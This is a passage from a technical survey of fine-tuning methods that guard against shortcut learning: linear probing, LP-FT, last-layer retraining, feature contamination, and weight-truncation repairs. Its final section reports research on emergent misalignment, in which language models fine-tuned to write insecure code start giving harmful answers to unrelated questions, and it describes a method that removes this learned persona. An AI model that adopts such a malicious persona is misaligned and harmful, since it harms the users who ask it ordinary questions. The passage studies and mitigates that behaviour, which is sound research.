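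Experiments with real networks partly support this account. Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point for each method by its accuracy on the shifted test data, which gives fine-tuning its best chance. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. They also found that fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary Living-17 images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear model the features in the empty directions do not move at all.

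### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT)

In the example, distortion occurs because the head starts far from its correct value, and the backbone changes while the head catches up. LP-FT avoids this in two steps:

1. Freeze the backbone and train only the head.
2. Train all the weights, starting from the pretrained backbone and the new head.

In the example, the first step gives v = 20/3. The training error is then zero, so the second step changes nothing and the output stays correct everywhere. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing alone would be enough. The evidence for the method in practice therefore comes from experiments.

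Across the datasets tested, LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) had the best average accuracy on both ordinary data (85.7%) and shifted data (68.9%). On the shift from CIFAR-10 to STL, it reached 90.7%, compared with 85.1% for linear probing and 82.4% for full fine-tuning. It scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1, where full fine-tuning alone had beaten linear probing. The main exception was on ordinary, unshifted satellite images, where LP-FT reached 51.8% and full fine-tuning reached 56.5%.

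LP-FT moved the features of Living-17 images about 20 times less than full fine-tuning did. This is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the small difference between ordinary and shifted images. The first step, linear probing, adds little computation. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues halved the length of both steps so that the total training length matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. Other researchers had used the two steps before as a practical trick, but not to improve accuracy on shifted data.

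### Linear probes on Waterbirds

The ranking is reversed on Waterbirds. Ghosal and Li trained linear probes on six networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and compared them with the same networks after full fine-tuning. The last column shows how well the linear probes fit the worst group of the training set.

| Network | Worst group, full fine-tuning | Worst group, linear probing | Worst training group, linear probing |
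|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 68.3% | 80.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 85.5% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 71.7% | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| BiT R50x3 | 80.5% | 68.3% | 100% |
| BiT R101x1 | 77.5% | 64.9% | 98.2% |
| BiT R50x1 | 75.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% |

Full fine-tuning was better for every network, by 12 to 72 points. It also gave higher average accuracy, so there was no trade-off in these tests.

The linear probes failed in two ways. The heads on the BiT networks classified almost all the training images correctly but generalised poorly to new minority examples, which suggests that they had memorised the ones in the training set. The heads on the transformers misclassified many minority examples even in training. A linear head can memorise less when it receives fewer features, and it receives only 192 from ViT-Ti/16 and 768 from ViT-B/16, compared with at least 2,048 from the BiT networks. A head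 that cannot fit every image can still classify most of them correctly by using the background.

Ghosal and Li conclude that strong pretrained features are not sufficient for robustness. That is true of linear probing on the Waterbirds training set, but it does not mean the features are missing. Heads fitted to balanced data have done much better on other backbones never trained on Waterbirds. Ghosal and Li did not fit such heads to their six networks, so it is unknown how much of the failure comes from poor features, especially for ViT-Ti/16.

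### Why freezing does not remove a shortcut

Freezing the backbone preserves the core feature, but it also leaves the background feature at its pretrained strength. The head still learns its weights from biased data, so it can favour the shortcut, as it did in the worked examples with two features. Fine-tuning can change the strength of each feature. If it strengthens the bird feature relative to the background feature, the same 56 waterbirds on land can have more effect, though Ghosal and Li did not measure whether this happened.

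A change of domain causes a different kind of error from a broken shortcut. Suppose a network learns to recognise cats from photographs and then has to classify drawings. The head's weights on features such as ears and whiskers remain correct, but the backbone may no longer turn a drawing of ears into the feature for ears, and fine-tuning on photographs alone can make that more likely. When a shortcut breaks, the backbone still produces the right features, because it has processed many waterbirds and many forests and only their combination is rare. The error comes from the weight that the head gives to the forest, and freezing the backbone does not correct that weight.

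The theorem by Kumar and colleagues does not cover shortcuts that fail at test time, for two reasons. First, it concerns test inputs that have components in directions absent from the training inputs. In a simple model with one bird feature and one background feature, the minority examples in Waterbirds ensure that the training inputs cover both directions. Second, the comparison with linear probing assumes that the training data vary enough to determine every weight in the head. This assumption fails when bird and background are completely correlated in training and the backbone supplies them as separate features. The head then relies more on whichever feature is larger, so even pretrained features that are perfect in the theorem's sense do not prevent it from relying on the background.

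LP-FT does not solve this problem either, because its first step fits the head to the same biased data. In the tint experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fitting the head first made little difference.

### Feature contamination

Training a backbone can also damage its features when the background does not predict the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first trained a randomly initialized network to copy the good features of a pretrained network, usually a CLIP model, on the downstream training images. The two networks had the same architecture. The researchers then fitted linear heads to both.

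Good features on the training images did not guarantee good features on other images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the copy scored about the same as the original on ordinary data (98.3% and 98.2%) but lower on images from a new hospital (89.8% and 92.9%). On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between models trained in the usual way and the pretrained ones.

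Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain this gap, because the copy should inherit the original's shortcuts. This argument is not conclusive, because the copy could reproduce a feature for birds on the training images by relying partly on the background. The copied feature would then fail on a new background even though the original would not.

Their alternative explanation is a theorem about a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. The model of the data has core features mⱼ whose sign depends on the label y = ±1, and background features whose values are independent of the label:

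x = Σ_core y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ_background zⱼ mⱼ

In training, every zⱼ lies between 0 and 1. Early on, each unit in a large part of the network becomes active almost only for one class, which can be called its positive class. A gradient step then changes the unit's weight on background feature j in proportion to the average of

zⱼ · (1 if the image is from the positive class, −1 otherwise)

taken over the images for which the unit is active, as long as the network has not yet classified them by a sufficient margin. If the unit responded equally to both classes, the positive and negative terms would cancel. Because it responds almost only to the positive class, they do not, and the background gains weight along with the core features. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. In the shifted data, the background features take negative values. That lowers the unit's input and can switch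 the unit off, and the core feature is lost along with it. In a linear network, where units are never off, the terms cancel and no contamination occurs.

The theorem covers training from random weights. For pretraining, Zhang and colleagues offer only a conjecture, that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data keeps background features but represents them linearly, so that they no longer interfere with the core features. Their evidence comes from PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. They fitted linear classifiers to identify an image's style, and compared these classifiers' error with the accuracy on sketches of object classifiers trained without sketches.

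| Network | Error in recognising the style | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.06% | 91.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.19% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training on PACS | 1.02% | 76.5% |

The ranking fits the conjecture, but three networks are little evidence, and a style error of 1% is already low. In a second test, more units were active on average in an early part of CLIP than in its copy. Zhang and colleagues would expect this if different features used different units.

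If the conjecture is right, it favors freezing, because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could mix background and core features that pretraining had separated. But Zhang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Separation also helps only if the background does not predict the label in the training data. In Waterbirds it does, so a linear head can easily use a separated background as a shortcut.

### ImageNet-RIB and low-rank adaptation

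Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) later tested whether larger pretraining sets make fine-tuning safer. Their paper, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, is a revised account of the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, which uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one version, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. The benchmark score is the average change.

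They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lies between freezing and full fine-tuning. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction PQ, so the layer uses W + PQ. Here P has only 8 columns and Q only 8 rows, so training adjusts far fewer numbers than W contains.

The table gives results for the ViT-B/16 transformer. The first column of numbers is the average accuracy on the eight datasets before fine-tuning, and the other columns show the change in percentage points. OpenAI's pretraining set has 400 million captioned images, and LAION-2B has two billion.

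| Pretraining data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | LoRA | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 57.8% | −5.5 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI | 60.6% | −38.0 | −36.9 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | −37.1 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

The LAION-2B model was the most accurate before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning reduced its average accuracy to about 23%, well below the 44% of the model pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Linear probing preserved almost all of the LAION-2B model's accuracy.

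Feature distortion from a badly initialised head can't be the main cause, because all these models had also trained on ImageNet-1k and started with a working head. That is probably also why LP-FT made so little difference. Hwang and colleagues found the loss even after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, so unusual image styles were not necessary. The loss was smaller when they fine-tuned on more images. Among CLIP models with the same smaller architecture, ViT-B/32, it grew with the amount of pretraining data: 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.

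However, the training recipe had a very large effect. The main experiments used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. With the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model still fit the fine-tuning data almost perfectly but lost only 4.8 points, ending at about 57%. This is far above the ImageNet-1k model, which changed by less than three points from its original 42.7%. The models pretrained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data still had the largest losses, but whether they end up less accurate than a model with much less pretraining depends on the recipe.

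The LoRA figures look good partly because LoRA learned very little, and a model that barely changes keeps its robustness. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-1k model on ImageNet-R, its accuracy on the training images rose from 38.0% to 98.4% with full fine-tuning, to 60.4% with linear probing and to only 41.8% with LoRA. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on a LAION-2B model that had not trained on ImageNet-1k and used a head built from text descriptions, losing 52.5 points compared with 37.4. The comparison covers one LoRA rank and mostly one training recipe, so it doesn't show how LoRA compares with the alternatives in general.

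For the two ImageNet models in the table, combining the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks worked better than any of these methods. ImageNet-RIB tests robustness to changes in domain and image quality, not to shortcuts that stop working, so its support for linear probing does not conflict with the Waterbirds results.

### Freezing only some of the layers

If shortcut learning happened in only a few layers, freezing those and fine-tuning the rest might be enough. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such layers in four small image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They divided each network into six blocks, with the head as the last. They fine-tuned it separately on clean data, in which the shortcut carried no information about the label, and on skewed data, in which they altered 127 of every 128 images so that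 the shortcut matched the label. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error on clean test images was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. They aimed to trace the extra 16.1 points to particular blocks.

To do this, they trained hybrid networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. Two kinds of hybrid measure different effects:

- Encoding: the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from skewed data. The extra error that disappears is the early blocks' contribution to making the shortcut available.
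- Forgetting: the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. The extra error that remains is due to core features that the early blocks no longer pass on.

Moving the boundary one block at a time shows how much each block adds. The table gives each block's percentage of the extra error for ResNet-18. A small negative percentage means that including the block slightly reduced the extra error.

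| Effect and dataset | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 with a digit as watermark | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
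| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

No single block was responsible. Encoding mostly happened in earlier blocks than forgetting, but where it happened depended on the shortcut. The network encoded the watermark in earlier blocks than gender in CelebA, which it encoded mainly in the last block before the head.

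The forgetting value of 67.0 on Waterbirds means that training a new head on clean data removed about two thirds of the extra error, even though the backbone had learned from skewed data. This agrees with the success of refitted heads. The remaining third, about 5 points of error, came from damage to the backbone that a new head could not fix.

When the backbone instead learned from clean data and only the head from skewed data, the encoding figures show that almost none of the extra error on Waterbirds remained. Ghosal and Li's linear probes, whose heads also learned from biased data, did badly because their backbones came from general pretraining, which gives no particular reason to represent birds more strongly than backgrounds. The hybrid network's backbone had learned from bird pictures in which the background was useless for the task. A frozen backbone can therefore protect a head trained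 on biased data, but only if the backbone's own training has made the core feature dominant.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tried freezing all but one block of networks fine-tuned on skewed data. Their measurements explained about a third of the variation in how well this worked, and they recommend choosing the layers separately for each dataset and architecture. When Hwang and colleagues froze the layer of the LAION-2B model whose output changed most sharply during fine-tuning, the average loss grew from 38.1 to 50.1 points.

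## When is retraining the last layer enough?

Retraining the last layer is enough when the backbone still represents the core feature in a form that a linear head can use, and the data include examples where the shortcut fails. Waterbirds and CelebA meet both conditions, which helps explain why DFR did so well on them. Last-layer retraining has been weaker on medical images and on data with noisy labels. Versions without group labels work mainly to the extent that they balance the groups in some other way.

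### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests DFR on telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The shortcut is a coloured patch attached to the patient's skin. In the training set, 46% of the 14,445 benign images show a patch, but none of the 1,914 malignant images do. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. Their validation set had 60 images from each group. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 before and after they refitted its head.

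| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group with the lowest accuracy under the original head gained 21 points. But the lowest accuracy of any group rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%, because the new head misclassified more of the benign lesions without a patch.

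The original network was about as accurate on malignant lesions with a patch as on those without one, so the patch does not seem to explain most of its errors on malignant lesions. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, and a preference for the larger class could explain those errors. After refitting, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with a patch than on those without one, possibly because every patch on a malignant image was pasted and the new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. In that case, the balanced data would have introduced a new shortcut.

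Le and colleagues also examined individual features. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of them on the skin images, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the features it kept responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. Because a linear head cannot split such a mixed feature, it can only cancel the patch's contribution using other features, and here it kept very few. Le and colleagues judged what the features respond to from heat maps of a few example images. They warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not carry over to other datasets.

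DFR did worse on a chest X-ray task in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023). The network has to detect pneumonia in images from two collections, and it can use the collection an image came from as a shortcut. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% with ordinary training to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 64.2%. The backbone may not have represented the signs of pneumonia well, or the balanced data may not have been enough for a head to find them, but we can't tell which from these scores.

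### When ordinary training loses the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out a condition under which ordinary training preserves the core feature. In their model, the label equals the core feature plus a random error with standard deviation η_core. In the training data, the shortcut equals the label plus a random error with standard deviation η_spu. In practice, core noise can come from mislabelled images, and shortcut noise from minority examples. The prediction with the smallest squared error combines the two features:

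α · core + (1 − α) · shortcut, with α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

The network therefore relies more on whichever feature is less noisy. α is 0.9 if the shortcut's noise is three times the core feature's, and 0.1 if it is a third.

Suppose the backbone keeps only this combination, as a single feature. Once the correlation breaks, the shortcut contributes just noise, and a new head can only rescale the feature. With α = 0.9, very little rescaling is needed. With α = 0.1, restoring the core part to full strength means multiplying the feature by ten, which leaves the shortcut's noise at nine times its original size. Even the best new head is then a poor compromise between recovering the core part and limiting the noise, however much balanced data it is trained on.

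Ye and colleagues proved versions of this for a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data. When η_core is smaller than η_spu, the error after refitting approaches a value no greater than

(1 + η_core² / η_spu²) × the smallest possible error

which is less than twice the minimum. When η_core is larger, the error stays above the minimum, and it can become many times larger as the shortcut's noise shrinks relative to the core feature's. Waterbirds is a favourable case by this standard. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its shortcut noise at 5%, the share of minority examples. For CelebA, they put the shortcut noise at 42%.

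Ye and colleagues tested the condition by flipping some of the labels in the training and reweighting data, then measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images. At each noise level, they fitted a new head to an ImageNet backbone and another to the same backbone after ordinary training on the downstream data. Training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with no labels flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the shortcut's noise. On stacked digits and photographs, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. The CelebA results fit the condition less well. The researchers removed images until the shortcut's noise was 6%, but training still helped by 0.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped. The theorems compare trained features with the best possible ones, so they don't predict exactly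 when training becomes worse than keeping the pretrained features.

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, has three steps:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained backbone and find the directions in which the features vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA). Keep these directions as frozen features.
2. Train a second copy of the pretrained backbone on the labels to supply the remaining features, with a head on top of both sets.
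3. Refit the head on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

PCA ignores the labels, so it can keep a core feature that ordinary training would neglect because of noisy labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different shares of frozen features. Ye and colleagues froze a quarter of the features in their main experiments.

| Labels flipped | None frozen (ordinary training) | A quarter frozen | Half frozen | All frozen |
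|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

These figures use two groups, one for each background, because flipped labels make the usual four unreliable, so they can't be compared with other DFR scores. With 10% of the labels flipped, the frozen features alone did as well as any mixture, so Freeze then Train helped on this dataset mainly by keeping the pretrained features. However, ImageNet features are unusually good for birds. On CelebA, Freeze then Train improved on ordinary training by only 0.3 points, averaged over the noise levels.

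### Repairs with fewer group labels

To label the groups for DFR, someone has to know the shortcut and mark where it occurs. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests how much of the benefit remains without these labels. Its simplest alternative retrains the head on held-out data balanced by class but not by group.

They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). Its best version compares the fully trained network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most. It needs class labels for these examples only, as few as 20 in some cases, and then continues training the existing head on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

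| Method | Group labels for fitting the head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | none | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, unbalanced data | none | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New head, balanced classes | none | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | none | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | all reweighting data | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

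Waterbirds is a poor test of whether group labels are necessary. Its held-out images already show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so even the head trained without group balancing was trained on data in which the background did not predict the kind of bird.

On the other datasets, class balancing helps only as far as it also balances the groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) had already reported that large class and group imbalances occur together in these benchmarks. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises that share to 2.9%, still far below the 25% in DFR's balanced data. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing changed nothing.

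A small number of minority examples can be enough. LaBonte and colleagues began with a fully balanced reweighting set and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others of the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left, the retrained last layer still achieved 67% of the possible gain on average. For CelebA, the set at that point included 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

They also split the training data at random, trained the network on 95% of it, and retrained the head on the other 5% with balanced classes. On three of the four datasets, this beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 points, even though it used no extra data and both parts had the same group imbalance. MultiNLI was the exception, probably because the network needed the 5% held out for the head.

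Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, later found that the gain came mainly from balancing the classes, which also made the groups more even. Retraining the last layer gave large improvements when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. They had first suspected that training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, and that held-out data help because their features remain spread out. The experiments didn't support this, because the features had not collapsed after training of the usual length.

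### Can a network's own mistakes replace group labels?

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the method that Qiu and colleagues proposed, infers the minority examples from the network's mistakes. It trains the network on 80% of the data and retrains the head on the remaining 20%. Held-out example i gets a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β is larger for examples from the smaller class, and γ controls how strongly mistakes count. On Waterbirds, with γ = 4.4, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to the 25% each of a balanced set. AFR reached 90.4% on the worst group there.

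On CelebA it reached 82.0%, because no value of γ balanced the groups. Another group that the network often misclassifies is about 14 times as large as the group of blond men, and it receives most of the additional weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the most balanced weights from the predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. With group-balanced weights, the same backbone reached 86%. The method fell short here because the network's mistakes did not contain enough information about which photographs belonged to the minority group.

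A network's mistakes are also a poor guide to which examples need more weight when some labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues tested an earlier method, Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with more weight on the examples that a first network misclassified. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, JTT scored 78.6% on the worst group after refitting, nine points below ordinary training. JTT presumably gave extra weight to some of the mislabelled examples.

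Methods that fit the head without group labels usually still need some group-labelled examples to choose their settings. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) describes this tuning as critical to the methods' worst-group performance. Very few examples can be enough, though. When Qiu and colleagues tuned AFR on five group-labelled Waterbirds images, it obtained nearly all of its gain, while DFR overfitted to the same five and did worse than ordinary training.

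### Class imbalance and the collapse of worst-group accuracy

Balancing the classes can also backfire when the whole network is training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways of doing it:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal.
- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class.

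On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting made worst-group accuracy collapse as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, so upsampling shows the network each blond photograph 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network then overfits to the small group of blond men. They trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, and stopping early at the right time seemed to prevent the collapse. But finding that time requires group labels.

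Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA because it kept every blond man and removed only people who were not blond. It was harmful on Waterbirds, where cutting the larger class, landbirds, to the size of the smaller one leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. This combination did better than all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

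Part of the gain from splitting the data was probably a recovery from this collapse, because the baseline was a network trained with class-balanced sampling, the procedure that fails on CelebA and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues found that a new head can recover the worst-group accuracy of a well-balanced network even when the original training was badly balanced. The harm from poor class balancing is therefore largely in the head, where retraining can repair it with little compute.

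### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses what CLIP learned about language to find the minority examples. Its three-step method, PPA, keeps the backbone frozen at its pretrained weights, so it also avoids ordinary training on the downstream data.

The projection step removes from the image features every direction that corresponds to a class name. If the rows of Z are CLIP's text features for phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird", it multiplies the image features by

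Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

and trains a classifier on the result. With much of the information about the bird gone, this classifier has to rely more on the background. The examples it misclassifies are then likely to be minority examples.

The probing step divides the training set into inferred groups by label and by whether the biased classifier was right. It then trains a linear head to predict the group, adding τ · ln(π_g) to the score of group g during training, where π_g is the group's share of the data and τ is usually about 1. This offset accounts for how common each group is, so the weights don't need to encode it. When the method removes the offset for prediction, the head no longer favours the common groups.

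The aggregation step sums the weights of groups that share a label, producing an ordinary head with one score per class. On CLIP's ResNet-50, the final head has 4,096 trainable weights, or 0.016% of the network's 25.6 million. The overall figure in the abstract is under 0.01%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy for heads on frozen CLIP backbones. ViT-L/14 is the larger network.

| Method | Group labels for fitting the head | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
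|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probing | no | 7.9% | 11.9% | 65.9% | 28.3% |
| AFR | no | 48.4% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| DFR | yes | 73.2% | 80.0% | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| PPA | no | 84.3% | 91.1% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

Ordinary linear probing and PPA used the same features, so the features cannot explain the 76-point difference between them on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50. The inferred minority groups contained 80% of the worst group's training examples, though fewer than half of their examples belonged to it. The inferred groups were still accurate enough, since using the true group labels raised the score only to 86.8%. The offset mattered more than the projection, because the score was 54.4% without the offset and 81.6% without the projection.

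Zhu and colleagues still needed group labels for the validation data, because they chose among the trained models by worst-group accuracy. They had no validation set for BAR, a dataset of six human actions in typical and unusual places. With the ResNet-50, PPA scored 76.8% on BAR and an ordinary head scored 54.9%, but CLIP scored 74.4% without any training on the task.

### Repairing the data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining and DFR fix different errors, using the satellite images of WILDS-FMoW, where a model must handle both later years and rare regions. They compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, and applied DFR to each. Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness in worst-region accuracy, and combining them gave the most.

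They then listed the images that each measure corrected, meaning those that the baseline usually got wrong and the improved model usually got right over 64 runs. The images corrected by pretraining and by DFR overlapped little, and combining the two measures corrected most of the images in both groups. This supports their view that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs while DFR deals with biases in the training set, but it does not show that either measure fixed every error of the kind it addresses.

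Their other experiment corrected the data instead of the head. They edited CelebA photographs of women, changing blond hair to another colour or the reverse and leaving everything else the same. The new dataset included both the original and edited versions, so age, hairstyle and other attributes no longer predicted the label. Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and more effective robustness than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA.

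The 64 images contained no men, so the model had to extend what it learned about women's hair to men's. Pretrained models did this better than models trained from scratch. The latter also became more robust on the edited data, but needed many more images to reach a comparable accuracy. Balancing the number of images per group worked less well than editing. Another advantage of editing is that the person preparing the data has to know what defines the label, but doesn't need a list of every shortcut. However, they must be able to change the core feature alone, which is much easier for hair colour than for a disease in an X-ray.

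All these repairs need at least a few examples, real or edited, in which the shortcut fails. Methods that look for several different classifiers are meant for data with no such examples.

### Truncating the update to a language model

A language model that has learned to generate text in a certain way has no small task head to refit, so two repairs from 2026 act on the weight changes throughout the network. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, start from the difference ΔW between a layer's weights before and after full fine-tuning. The singular value decomposition writes this difference as a sum of simple parts, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

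ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

They keep the first k parts, discard the rest (the tail) and add the result back to the pretrained weights. This involves no further training.

They tested the method on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and on four tasks, including CivilComments and MultiNLI. The gap in accuracy between majority and minority examples shrank by 23% to 68% across all twelve combinations of model and task, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the parts. The largest reduction in the gap, on CivilComments, was about threefold, less than the "up to fivefold" reported in the abstract. Keeping the smallest parts or a random selection worked less well.

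Truncation needs no labels, but choosing how much to keep does. Sun and Troitskii report the setting that reduced the gap most, which they could identify only because their evaluation data had group labels. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its pretrained state.

Under complete correlation, every negative film review in the training set had an added marker, and the fine-tuned model scored 51% on reviews where the marker was uninformative. Truncation to 5% of the parts raised the score to 87%, but the model had scored 88% before any fine-tuning, so truncation had only undone the training.

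### GRASP

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of unwanted correlation in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. They attribute this to a malicious persona common to all the training examples, which the model learns along with the task.

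Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice with low-rank adaptation. From the first run it keeps only the largest part of each layer's update, the direction uvᵀ. It then starts again from the pretrained weights and removes this direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how far the gradient points along that direction. The model keeps whatever it already had along uvᵀ, but the second run adds almost nothing to it.

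Why should the largest part be the persona? Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that every example pushes the model towards the persona in the same direction, with average strength a. The task pushes it in many directions, because insecure code can contain many different flaws. If the average task gradient has size m and spreads evenly over r directions, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

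1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. An overlap of 1 would be perfect. With a push towards the persona ten times as strong as the task's and r = 16, the bound is 0.95. If the task is simple or the persona's push is weak, the bound guarantees nothing, and GRASP might remove part of the task.

In the main experiment, a coding model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.0% with GRASP. Excluding incoherent answers, the rate fell from 4.0% to 0.0%. Success at the fine-tuning task, writing insecure code, fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. A variant that used labelled answers to find the direction kept misalignment to 1.0% after one pass through the data, but it rose to 9.8% after two.

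GRASP's correction was less complete on financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the training documents leaned politically to the right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics by 0.137, and GRASP limited the rise to 0.061. The substance of the financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so both methods made its advice worse on this dataset. None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy.

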